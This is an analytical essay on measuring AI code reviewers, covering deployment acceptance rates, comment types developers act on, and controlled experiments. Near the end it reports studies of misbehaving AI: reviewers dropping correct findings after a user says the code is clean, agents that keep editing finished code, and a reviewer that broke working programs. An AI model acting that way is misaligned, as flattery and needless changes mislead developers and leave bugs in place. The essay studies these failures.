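Google's earlier tool, AutoCommenter, provides stronger evidence about speed. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes its release between 2022 and 2023. The tool checked code against the company's written coding guidelines, such as those on naming and documentation, so that human reviewers could concentrate on whether the code worked. It is also dated, since its model could read only about 200 lines of code at a time.

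In July 2023, Google switched the tool on for about half its developers, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, selection or an existing trend cannot easily explain the results. There was no statistically significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments and responses they needed. Coding speed improved slightly.

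This is a reason to be cautious about claims of large time savings that rest on weaker comparisons, but it doesn't refute Atlassian's 31%. AutoCommenter posted on only about 4% of changed files, so it might barely affect the average review even if it were helpful. Google also withheld the absolute numbers, so readers can't tell how small an effect the test could have detected.

Google explains unusually well how it estimated that developers resolved about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments. Its researchers took 6,000 pairs of file versions, one from when the tool posted a comment and one from when the developer merged the change. In 50% of the pairs, the tool no longer raised the same comment on the merged version. The researchers inspected 40 of those cases by hand and found that the developer had directly fixed the issue in 80% of them, which gives the overall estimate of 40% (50% × 80%).

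With only 40 cases inspected, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 45%. The inspection also showed that an automatic count can overstate how many comments were dealt with, since one in five that seemed to have been dealt with had disappeared for some other reason.

### Correct comments that developers ignore

ByteDance measures both whether review comments are correct and whether developers act on them. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that checks code against 219 rules, then uses a second model to remove comments that are likely wrong. Their "Outdated Rate" is the share of comments seen by developers in a given week for which a later commit changes at least one flagged line. They acknowledge that such a change doesn't prove the comment caused it.

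For Go code, the Outdated Rate reached 26.7% after 18 weeks, compared with 35% to 46% for human comments at the company. Staff who checked samples by hand judged up to 75% of the tool's comments correct. If both figures applied to the same comments, at least 48 of every 100 were correct but led to no change in the flagged lines. Some of these were probably trivial. One comment shown in the paper followed the company's guidelines in objecting to an unexplained number in the code, but received a thumbs down.

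The two measures also moved separately over time. In the first ten weeks, precision improved while the Outdated Rate stayed at about 15%. The Outdated Rate later rose to about 20%, and then to 26.7% after the team began removing rules that scored poorly on either measure in week 14. The last increase therefore came at least partly from changing the mix of comments, as with reviewer B's filter in the invented example. Sun and colleagues don't say which rules they removed, so it is unclear whether any of them caught serious defects.

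The team prioritized precision over recall, partly to keep developers from ignoring the tool. In a test on 1,397 examples, the second model raised the precision of comments about code defects from 54% to 69% but lowered recall for those defects from 44% to 34%. It discarded only 7% of the maintainability problems that the first stage had found but almost a quarter of the defects, a loss that the Outdated Rate could not have revealed.

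Huawei's *iCodeReviewer* comments only on security. Developers on one production line accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java, compared with about 49% and 39% for the tool it replaced. This is a counterexample to the worry that developers resist comments about serious problems. If these rates are typical, a review tool can achieve a high acceptance rate without commenting on minor issues such as variable names.

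But the evidence for that is thin. The trial lasted one week, the paper doesn't define acceptance or give the number of comments, and the rate on a second production line remained low. In a separate test on code that Huawei's reviewers had already examined, the tool found 63% of the known security issues, and engineers rated 40% of its comments misleading. About half the programs in that test were harmless code that someone had flagged by mistake, so the test was probably harder than ordinary work.

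### Figures from the makers' own pages

The newest acceptance rates are self-reported and come with less detail about the methods. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, sells a reviewer called Bugbot. When a pull request merges, Cursor uses a language model to decide which of the reported bugs the author has resolved. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the share of reported bugs resolved rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78.13%.

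Zhao applies the same method to competitors on public repositories and reports 63.49% for Greptile, 48.96% for CodeRabbit, 46.69% for GitHub Copilot and 45.07% for OpenAI's Codex. Using one definition for every product makes the comparison fairer than one based on figures from separate companies. However, the products reviewed different pull requests, and the company that designed the measure came first.

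Zhao takes the 52% figure to mean that the remaining reports were false positives. ByteDance's results suggest this is a mistake, since many correct comments there led to no change. Cursor's method would also count the double refund warning as a false positive, because Dana merged without fixing the bug.

Cursor says the number of issues Bugbot found per run nearly doubled in six months, while its resolution rate rose from 52% to 76%. This implies that developers resolved nearly three times as many reported bugs per run, so Cursor didn't raise the rate simply by reporting fewer issues. The figures don't show how serious the bugs were, and easier ones could account for part of the increase. *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026), a later update, reports a further 10% increase in bugs found per review.

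ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, reports that OpenAI employees changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. OpenAI also asked people to judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and found that a model trained for code review made fewer incorrect comments, which is better evidence of correctness than the 52.7% figure.

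### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These rates measure different events, across different sets of comments.

| Tool | Source | What counts as success | Comments included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RovoDev (Atlassian) | Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Commented lines change and the issue is resolved | Six days in July 2025 | 38.7% |
| Beko's reviewer | Cihan and colleagues | The author chooses "Resolved" | 1,408 comments on merged pull requests | 73.8% |
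| AutoCommenter (Google) | Vijayvergiya and colleagues | The tool stops raising the comment, adjusted after a manual check | 6,000 pairs of file versions | About 40% |
| iCodeReviewer (Huawei) | *iCodeReviewer* | Developers "accept" the comment; no further definition | Security comments from one production line in one week | 84% (C and C++), 71% (Java) |
| BitsAI-CR (ByteDance) | Sun and colleagues | Any flagged line changes | Comments on Go code that developers saw | 26.7% |
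| Bugbot (Cursor) | Zhao | A language model judges that the author addressed the comment | 50,310 public pull requests | 78.13%, self-reported |
| Codex (OpenAI) | ZenML | The author changes code in response | Comments inside OpenAI | 52.7%, self-reported |

The same tool's rate can vary widely with the definition used. Google's figure would be 50% without the manual check. Cursor reports that teams merge just over 35% of the fixes Bugbot writes. That is less than half of Bugbot's resolution rate, because developers can also fix a bug in another way. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* cites a lower figure for another Google tool, which proposes edits in response to human reviewers. Code authors used those edits to address 7.5% of all reviewer comments, a figure that doesn't measure how many of the comments were right.

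The rate also depends on which comments are counted. Google found that 80% of AutoCommenter's comments would have landed on lines the author hadn't modified, and hid them because developers rarely act on such comments. Leaving them out of the count raises the rate. The two tools also look for different kinds of problems. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that Codex posts only about issues in two high-priority classes, while AutoCommenter mostly enforces coding guidelines. Codex's 52.7% and AutoCommenter's 40% are therefore rates for quite different kinds of comments.

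Some counts have no clear link to review. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that developers at the Japanese company GA technologies run on their own work before opening a pull request. In automatic mode, the tool can repair the code and record the comment as "fixed" without a decision by the developer. One edit can also count as a fix for several comments. The authors warn that their rates are not comparable with those for pull requests.

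Comparing each tool with human reviewers at the same company removes some of these differences. RovoDev's rate is 87% of the rate for human comments at Atlassian, and BitsAI-CR's is between 58% and 76% of the human rate at ByteDance. Comparing these ratios is fairer than comparing the raw rates of 38.7% and 26.7%, because each company applied one definition to both kinds of reviewer. The ratios would still favour a tool that left difficult problems to people, because its comments would be easier to act on than theirs.

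## Which review comments developers act on

Tuning an AI reviewer for acceptance will push it towards comments about names and layout only if developers accept those more often than comments about bugs. Four studies allow this comparison. In two, developers accepted functional comments less often, and in the other two there was almost no difference.

Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, tested a review assistant at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on open-source Python projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, sorted developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer. Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Types of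 Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, tracked RovoDev's comments at Atlassian.

| Study | What counts as acceptance | Functional comments accepted | Evolvability comments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olewicki and colleagues, Mozilla | A human reviewer publishes the tool's draft | 4.8% of 331 | 18.2% of 66 (refactoring) |
| Olewicki and colleagues, Ubisoft | The same | 5.2% of 1,005 | 18.6% of 172 (refactoring) |
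| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the thread as resolved | 66.7% of 22,852 | 73.8% of 30,020 |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply agrees to act | 36.5% of 23,581 | 35.8% of 7,492 |
| Goldman and colleagues | A later commit changes the commented line | 41.9% of 952 (bugs) | 43.3% of 1,354 (readability) |

Each study defines acceptance differently, so only the comparison within each row means much. The rates for Cynthia and colleagues come from adding up their counts for comments with and without replacement code. Their chart by category shows how the resolved comments divide among categories. Functional defects made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments, though the paper describes this figure as the resolution rate for functional defects. Developers resolved 54.8% of Codex's comments overall.

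### How far to trust the rates

Unlike most AI reviewers, the RevMate tool tested at Mozilla and Ubisoft showed its comments only to the human reviewer. It drafted them with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the reviewer could publish a draft, with or without edits, or ignore it and pick a reason from a list. The trials involved 59 reviewers, who published 8.1% of the drafts they evaluated over five weeks at Mozilla and 7.2% over six weeks at Ubisoft.

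Acceptance in this trial therefore measures whether a reviewer was willing to show a comment to a colleague, at Ubisoft under the reviewer's own name. Reviewers may well hesitate longer over a possible bug than over a tidier way to write the same code, since a false bug report is more embarrassing. At Ubisoft, code authors later changed the surrounding code for 74% of the published drafts and 73% of the comments that people had written.

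The gap between refactoring and functional comments was statistically significant at both companies. A language model assigned the types, and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random labelling errors would normally narrow a gap like this, so they probably didn't cause it. A more serious complication is that GPT-4o was told to look for possible bugs and "major readability regressions", so a refactoring draft had to concern something substantial, while a functional draft could be speculative. About 80% of the drafts at Mozilla and 85% at Ubisoft were functional, and an older model told to look for bugs in every change will raise many false alarms.

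Even at these low rates, functional comments made up about 68 of the 119 that reviewers accepted, because RevMate drafted so many of them. If the tool had posted only refactoring comments, its acceptance rate would have more than doubled, but reviewers would have lost most of the comments they chose to publish. Reviewer B's filter has the same effect in the invented example.

The gap in Cynthia and colleagues' data is only seven percentage points, and part of it comes from differences between tools. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's, and a much lower share of Codex's. Most of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concern functional problems, while Copilot's cover a wide range. Most comments from Cursor and Codex, the two tools with lower rates, therefore probably fall in the functional group.

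If every Cursor and Codex comment was functional, a rough calculation suggests that developers resolved between 68% and 72% of Copilot's functional comments, compared with about 74% of evolvability comments. The first figure is a range because the authors excluded some 1,600 comments that AI agents had resolved and didn't report which tools had posted them. Developers probably still resolved Copilot's functional comments less often than its evolvability comments, but the difference may be small.

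*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that a closed thread is also weak evidence of a fix, and some "resolved" labels are false.

The study's dates also conflict. The authors say they collected the data in early 2026 and kept only pull requests created up to December 2023. Yet they also required each project to have a pull request from after December 2024, and GitHub only began building Copilot code review in 2024. "2023" is presumably a mistake for a later year, but readers can't be sure which versions of the tools the rates describe.

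Lin and colleagues found nearly equal rates, but only among comments that developers had answered in writing. They collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments posted in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025, and kept the 31,073 (about 9%) that had written replies. GPT-5.1 then sorted the replies, in substantial agreement with human labels (a kappa of 0.74). Developers have more reason to reply when they disagree with a comment, since they can apply a change they agree with, such as a rename, without replying.

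Of the 31,073 comments in the sample, only five concerned naming and eight concerned layout, the kinds of comment at the centre of the worry. Either CodeRabbit rarely posts such comments, or developers rarely answer them. Most of the evolvability comments proposed a different implementation, a restructuring or better documentation, all of which take more thought than a rename. The near-equal rates show that developers who reply are no more willing to restructure code than to fix a reported bug, but the rates provide little evidence about comments that take a second to apply.

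In the same data, the share of replies that accepted the comment rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, while the share of comments about functional problems rose by about 0.7 points a month. This doesn't fit well with the worry that CodeRabbit can raise acceptance only by making more easy comments, because the share about functional problems should then have fallen as acceptance rose. Better underlying models may explain both increases, and the trend covers only comments with replies.

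At Atlassian, the difference in resolution rates between readability and bug comments could easily be due to chance. Goldman and colleagues took a random sample of 4,000 RovoDev comments from June and July 2025 and counted a comment as resolved if a later commit modified the exact line it was on. This measure favours readability comments, because renaming a variable changes the flagged line, whereas a developer may fix a bug somewhere else. Developers may therefore act on bug comments somewhat more often than the measured rate of 41.9%.

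Other features of the study could hide a real gap. RovoDev discards drafts that seem unlikely to lead to a code change, so the bug comments in the sample may already be the ones developers find easiest to act on. Some comments about code that misbehaves are also counted in the categories that developers resolve least. Missing checks for empty values count as "design", which has the lowest rate at 28.6%, and security problems count as "maintainability", at 36.2%. Agreement between the model that assigned the categories and human annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42).

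Atlassian's tool doesn't seem to have reached these rates by avoiding comments about bugs. In a separate comparison on 300 merged pull requests, 18.2% of its comments concerned bugs, compared with 6.5% of human reviewers' comments. But Atlassian says the tool targets the issues "developers most often act on", which it lists as readability, bugs and maintainability. The list omits design and, presumably, some missing checks for empty values.

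### Comments that are easy to apply

Whether a comment includes replacement code matters more than its type. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, people accepted 75.5% of comments with an inline suggestion and 64.6% without one. An inline suggestion was also the strongest predictor of acceptance in a regression that controlled for length, writing quality and kind of explanation. It multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6.

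The difference between functional and evolvability comments nearly disappears among comments with replacement code:

| | Functional | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments with an inline suggestion | 42% | 67% |
| Accepted, with an inline suggestion | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| Accepted, without one | 61.3% | 68.9% |

The last figure is calculated from the counts in the paper, where it is printed as 67%. If functional comments had included replacement code as often as evolvability comments did, their acceptance rate would have risen from 66.7% to about 70%, narrowing the gap between the two types by almost half. If evolvability comments had instead included replacement code only as often as functional comments did, the gap would have narrowed by about a quarter.

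Attaching replacement code to more bug reports might get more bugs fixed, but the data can't establish that. Tools probably attach replacement code mainly when the fix is small and local, so developers may act on these comments more because the problems are easy than because the code is supplied. A developer can apply a new variable name with one click. To prevent the double refund, Dana has to create a request number before the first attempt and pass it to every later one, which may mean editing several parts of the program.

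Developers were slightly less likely to accept longer comments overall. The pattern was clearer for functional comments, where accepted ones had a median length of 480 characters and the others 634. For evolvability comments, length made no practical difference. The paper suggests that reviewers write longer functional comments when they need to explain how the code behaves when it runs and what could go wrong. If so, a toolmaker who shortens comments to raise acceptance could remove the explanation a developer needs to see that the bug is real. Comments that argued from a "what if" scenario, like the double refund warning, also tended to be accepted less often than those that cited a rule or stated a benefit.

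Together, the measured features predicted acceptance poorly. The regression scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The model leaves out most of what decides whether a developer accepts a comment, and it has no variable for whether the comment is correct.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of simpler tools, reported similar findings on presentation. It examined AI reviewers that projects run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks, and compared 4,486 comments from four tools with 1,166 comments from people in the same projects and periods. One language model judged whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and a second judged whether later edits to the file carried it out.

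Developers addressed 60% of the human comments. They addressed 19.2% and 6.5% of the comments from the two tools that commented on individual blocks of changed lines, and 4.2% and 0.9% from the two that commented on a whole file at once. Concise comments, comments with code snippets, and comments from reviews a developer asked for were more likely to lead to changes.

Vagueness explains only a little of why authors address the tools' comments less often than human reviewers' comments. Among the comments that the first model judged specific, authors still addressed about 75% of the human ones and 25% of those from the best tool. Many of the tools' comments also could not count as addressed, because nobody edited the file again before merging. This was true of 87% of the whole-file comments and 8% of the human ones.

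These rates are broken down by tool, so they don't show whether developers favoured easy comments over bug reports. The tools are also dated, and the researchers removed about three quarters of the eligible tool comments because they were not in English. The results still matter for comparisons between comment types, because where and how a tool posts its comments can produce a larger gap than any the newer studies found between types.

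### Wrong, or right but not worth the effort

A developer can decline a functional comment because it is wrong, or because it is right but the fix seems to take more work than it is worth. A filter trained to predict rejection, such as the one Lin and colleagues built, would remove both kinds of comment. Edited lines and closed threads don't show why a developer declined a comment, so the useful evidence comes from studies that record the reason.

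Developers' replies to CodeRabbit are the best evidence of this sort because they give reasons by type of comment. Lin and colleagues divided rejections into those where the comment was invalid and those where it was valid but didn't suit the developer's intentions or habits.

| Developer's reply | Functional | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the comment | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Asks a colleague about it | 7.3% | 7.5% |
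| Rejects it as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejects it although valid | 21.1% | 31.6% |

Developers rejected functional and evolvability comments at almost the same overall rate, but for different reasons. Excluding invalid comments and open discussions, they accepted 63% of functional comments and 53% of evolvability comments, so when developers believed a comment, they were more likely to act on it if it concerned a bug. This suggests that developers reject functional comments mainly because they think the comments are wrong, and that toolmakers could best raise acceptance by making their bug reports more accurate.

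The "invalid" label is a weak point because it records the developer's opinion. Dana replied that the payment company discards duplicate requests, so GPT-5.1 would have classified the double refund warning as a false positive. Mistakes of this kind probably affect functional comments most, because claims about how a program behaves are harder to check than claims about how it reads. Comments about a program's connections to outside systems, such as the refund warning, had the highest invalid rate of any common type, at 40.8%.

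Many of the complaints were probably justified, though. According to Lin and colleagues, 43% of the false positives came from CodeRabbit misinterpreting the code under review, and another 43% from its limited understanding of the whole system. The invalid group also includes comments that were redundant or outside the purpose of the pull request. Out-of-scope comments made up 10% of all rejections, but such comments can still describe real bugs.

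The last row of the table represents nearly 5,000 functional comments that developers declined without disputing them. Some of these decisions were sensible. In one example, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling, and the developer replied that none was intended in a prototype. Nobody has checked how many of the other decisions left a serious bug in place, so the figure shows only that developers declined many valid bug reports.

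At Ubisoft, reviewers who ignored a draft comment could mark it as a useful tip for themselves or for the author. Counting these tips along with the published comments, Olewicki and colleagues found that reviewers valued 29% of the functional drafts and 25% of the refactoring drafts, a difference that chance could explain. Nearly a quarter of the functional drafts were useful but unpublished, compared with about 6% of the refactoring drafts, so an acceptance rate would have missed most of the functional drafts that reviewers valued.

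Mozilla's reviewers disagreed, valuing 36% of the refactoring drafts and only 19% of the functional ones. Mozilla also required a verdict on every draft, whereas Ubisoft's reviewers opened about a third of theirs without giving one. Across all types, Mozilla's reviewers dismissed 35% of the drafts as trivial and 33% as incorrect. The paper doesn't break these two reasons down by type, so it's unclear whether reviewers rejected functional drafts mainly because they were incorrect.

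Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in comment threads that had stayed open. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment or fixed the problem without closing the thread. Developers called the comment incorrect in 67 discussions. In another 44 they put the change off or called the current code an acceptable trade-off, and in 112 they said the code was deliberate, which can mean either that the tool misread correct behaviour or that the developer knowingly accepted a flaw. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 open threads received any reply, so developers who didn't reply may have had different reasons.

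Better data would be easy to collect. Beko's "Closed" label already marked comments that, according to Cihan and colleagues, were not faulty but went unimplemented for another reason. GitHub's new options for resolving a Copilot comment make a similar distinction. Combining such labels with the type of comment would show how often developers decline to act on bug reports they believe. Someone would still have to check the code to find the reports that developers wrongly disbelieve.

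Some older research avoids relying on developers' opinions by using findings that a machine can verify. A mutation testing tool makes a small deliberate error in a program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If the tests still pass, they have a gap. *Please fix this mutant* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2023) studied what developers did when such gaps appeared during code review. Developers resolved 38% of all the mutants and 60% of the "productive" ones, meaning those worth acting on. About 40% of the worthwhile findings went unresolved, although the gaps were beyond dispute. A missing test is usually less urgent than a bug, so developers may leave a smaller share of confirmed bugs unresolved.

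Developers can also leave comments from human reviewers unresolved when the work is large. In *Potential Technical Debt and Its Resolution in Code Reviews* (2022), a study of the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt, developers resolved 81% of 163 shortcuts and unfinished pieces of work that came up in review. They resolved far fewer of those that concerned the software's requirements, possibly because they postponed them.

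The studies of acceptance by comment type provide little evidence about security, where declining a valid comment could do the most damage. Goldman and colleagues include security in maintainability, and neither Lin and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues give it a category. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, the model labelled only one of about 1,600 comments as a security comment.

The closest substitute is CodeRabbit's validation category, which covers missing checks on input, a common source of security holes. Developers rejected 23.8% of its 5,496 comments despite agreeing that they were valid, the highest share for any functional type. Many missing checks are harmless, so not all of these roughly 1,300 comments point to security holes. Huawei's security-only tool had high acceptance rates, which suggests that developers will act on security comments when they believe them, though the trial lasted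 only a week.

### When an agent answers the review

All these rates depend on who responds to the comment and how well they know the project. Cynthia and colleagues compared core developers, the most active fifth of each project's contributors, with everyone else. In the discussions they read, core developers defended the code as deliberate in 29% of cases, compared with 17% for the others. The less active developers were more likely to call a comment incorrect (19% against 11%), but they were also more likely to have accepted it without closing the thread (32% against 19%).

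Other AI systems increasingly read review comments. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that LeadDev, which runs events and publications for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an alternative to that arrangement, sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

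Agents also act on comments and close threads. In the data from Cynthia and colleagues, AI agents resolved about 4% of the resolved comments, and in 23 of the 470 discussions a developer replied by telling an agent to make the change or look at the problem again. The researchers wanted to capture human judgement, so they excluded agent-resolved threads when they measured usefulness. A vendor that counts every closed thread would include them.

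Acceptance by an agent means something different from acceptance by a person. Effort should matter less, because an agent can rewrite a retry mechanism almost as readily as it can rename a variable. More of the correct comments that take more work to address might then lead to fixes, and easy comments would have less of an advantage. But developers also reject mistaken comments, while an agent that follows every instruction will carry out the wrong ones too. It might respond to the double refund warning by adding the request number that Dana thought unnecessary, or to one of CodeRabbit's false positives by adding code for a problem that doesn't exist. The log would record both comments as accepted.

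In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. However, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, which makes it harder to judge a comment about a subtle bug. As agents reply to more of the comments, acceptance rates could rise because the comments are better or because agents accept them more readily than people do. Vendors would need to report human and agent acceptances separately for anyone to tell which.

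## Controlled experiments on resolved comments and on reviewers that give way

Deployment records show whether a developer edited a line or closed a thread, but not whether the program worked better afterwards. Experimenters can check this by planting known faults and running tests before and after each change. Most of these experiments use small programs or quiz questions, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

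### Edited lines and faults that remain

Alenezi wrote 12 small Python programs for *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*. Each has a fault, a review comment describing it, and six or seven hidden tests that define a complete fix. Alenezi then applied 13 scripts of developer actions, such as a cosmetic edit followed by a fix, or a fix that a later change undoes. This produced 441 concerns, each followed through about three revisions. The hidden tests showed whether the fault was present at each revision.

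The study compares those results with a signal like the changed-line rates that companies report. Under this signal, a concern counts as resolved from the first revision in which the commented lines no longer appear exactly as they were, and it stays resolved in all later revisions.

One program has a function, `parse_quantity`, that turns text into a number. A reviewer points out that it accepts "-3", although it should reject zero and negative numbers.

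| Revision | What the developer did | Is the fault gone? | Changed-line signal | Does the reviewer's example, "-3", now pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrote the original code | No | Open | No |
| 1 | Reformatted the line | No | Resolved | No |
| 2 | Rejected negative numbers but still accepted zero | No | Resolved | Yes |
| 3 | Moved the check to a helper function and made it reject zero too | Yes | Resolved | Yes |
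| 4 | Changed the helper so that it accepts zero again | No | Resolved | Yes |

The signal switches to "resolved" because the layout changed, and it is correct at revision 3 only by coincidence. Testing the reviewer's own example works better, but it misses the problem with zero. At revision 4 the fault returns, although nobody has changed the function the comment was about.

Across all the histories, the fault was still present in 631 concern–revision pairs, and the signal marked 460 of them (72.9%) as resolved. One concern can appear in several pairs, so this does not mean that 73% of comments were wrongly closed. When the signal marked a concern as resolved, it was correct 53% of the time, compared with 47% for marking every concern as resolved at every revision.

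These percentages can't be used as estimates for real projects, because Alenezi decided what the imaginary developers would do. Cosmetic edits account for 194 of the 460 errors, largely because three of the 13 scripts begin with a cosmetic edit. Without those cases, the error rate would be 61%. Alenezi also designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example. Nobody knows how often real developers reformat a flagged line and leave the bug in place, and many edit the line because of the comment. Google's manual check of AutoCommenter found that developers had directly fixed most of the issues it covered. That check concerned a different signal, but it suggests that the real error rate could be far below 73%.

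Alenezi proposes a follow-up with about 300 concerns from at least 15 real code repositories, in which two people would judge every revision. If closed threads closely matched verified repairs, that would count against the paper's argument.

The study covers only faults that a test can detect, and changed-line rates are probably least reliable for those faults. When a developer edits the line under a comment about a variable's name, they have usually renamed the variable. But an edit can easily leave a bug in place, as happened when Dana added an error message to the line without fixing the double refund. Changed-line rates may therefore overstate how many bugs developers fix, although they also miss fixes made in other files.

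Tests written from the comment itself do much better. One AI agent, which saw only the comments and the original code, wrote three tests for each comment. When those tests were rerun after every change to the relevant code, the share of remaining faults counted as resolved fell to 13%. This figure uses a second agent's separate definition of a complete fix, which gave a different result from Alenezi's hidden tests in 92 of 1,284 assessments. The differences came mostly from comments that left the reviewer's intention unclear, so even running the code doesn't always show whether a concern is resolved.

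### Programs before and after an AI review

A comment can also lead to a change that makes the code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted both improvements and damage on 116 programming-contest problems. One model drafted a solution. A second model read the problem and the draft, without running any code, and returned a final program. The researchers ran hidden tests on both versions.

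| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Passed after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

The reviewer's version automatically replaced the draft, so all four pairs effectively had a 100% acceptance rate. Yet the change in the number of working programs ranged from a gain of 21 to a loss of 10. Counting only fixes would also hide the damage, since the two reviewers of Claude's drafts each fixed three programs, but one of them broke 13.

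Part of the difference comes from Claude's drafts, which failed on only 10 problems, so a reviewer had little to repair and 106 working programs it could break. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method of computing medians with one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest that helpful reviews tend to repair one flaw and keep the rest of the program, while harmful ones start over. However, they read only selected cases and did not count rewrites.

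The reviewer in this experiment had to return a whole program rather than leave a comment for the author to judge. In an ordinary pull request, the author, a colleague or the automated tests would catch some of the damage. The loss from GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's drafts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). At least one "fix" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the draft.

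The experiment most resembles a workflow in which an AI agent carries out every review comment. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that coding agents keep editing under repeated requests even after recognising that the work is complete. Some remove code they added a few turns earlier. If such an agent worked with a reviewer that always found something to mention, the agent could keep changing sound code, and the log would record every change as an accepted comment.

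Evidence from real projects is less direct. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Code size and complexity increased more after developers adopted suggestions from AI agents than after they adopted suggestions from people. Larger code is not necessarily worse, since adding a missing safety check also adds lines. The study is also observational, so AI agents and people may have been commenting on different problems.

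### Human reviewers who start from an AI review

In many teams, a colleague reads the AI reviewer's comments before deciding whether to approve the change. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how reading them affects the colleague's own review. The finding about issue severity that Kamalı and colleagues cite seems to come from this experiment.

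The researchers planted 48 problems, most of them evolvability problems, in 12 small programs. They recruited 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, who completed 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, and a third started from a review by GPT-4. The remaining third started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatically generated.

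Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They reported more low-severity issues than developers who worked alone, but no measurable increase in high-severity ones. Critics of acceptance rates worry that a high rate can occur without this kind of improvement on serious problems.

With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the researchers asked it only for "a detailed code review", without telling it to look for bugs. A current tool might well help reviewers find more serious problems.

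The effect on where developers looked may last longer. Developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of a program, while those who started from an AI review mostly stayed with the places it pointed to. This somewhat supports the idea that Tom might read less carefully outside the lines the tool commented on. Tufano and colleagues did not find that developers with an AI review caught significantly fewer serious problems. But a team that relies on several reviewers to look in different places could lose some of that variety if they all start from the same AI review.

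Even the complete list of problems saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Google's randomised test of AutoCommenter also found no significant change in reviewing time.

No published experiment seems to have repeated this design with a 2026 model. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared AI reviews supplied at the start with an assistant that developers could question as they read. Developers generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that the reviews helped them find serious problems, since developers in Tufano's experiment approved of most of the AI review without finding more high-severity problems. In February 2026,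 *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* still listed controlled experiments on cooperation between human and AI reviewers as future work.

### Claims made before the review begins

An AI reviewer may also report too few problems because the author has already said the code is fine. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user even when doing so makes it less accurate. They attribute it partly to training on human approval.

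In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) tested this on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method. They gave two small open models the same code several times and changed only the request. In one version, they asked neutrally how severe the smell was. In others, they first made a claim, such as that the user was "100% confident" the code was clean or that an analysis tool had found no problems. The answer changed for 38% to 73% of the samples, depending on the model, the smell and the claim.

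That range doesn't show how often the models dropped a correct finding. Each leading request also told the model to answer "none", so the experiment can't separate deferring to an opinion from following an instruction. Many of the changed answers were probably improvements. The 73% figure comes from one model's answers about "feature envy", where a piece of code depends too heavily on another part of the program. The model apparently answered "none" every time under all three leading requests, so it must have reported feature envy in 73% of samples when asked neutrally. Only about 15% of such samples in the wider dataset contained it, so most of the changes removed false alarms.

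But the same model no longer detected any real defects. A reviewer that is told the code is clean and then reports nothing raises no false alarms and causes no disputes, but it also finds no defects.

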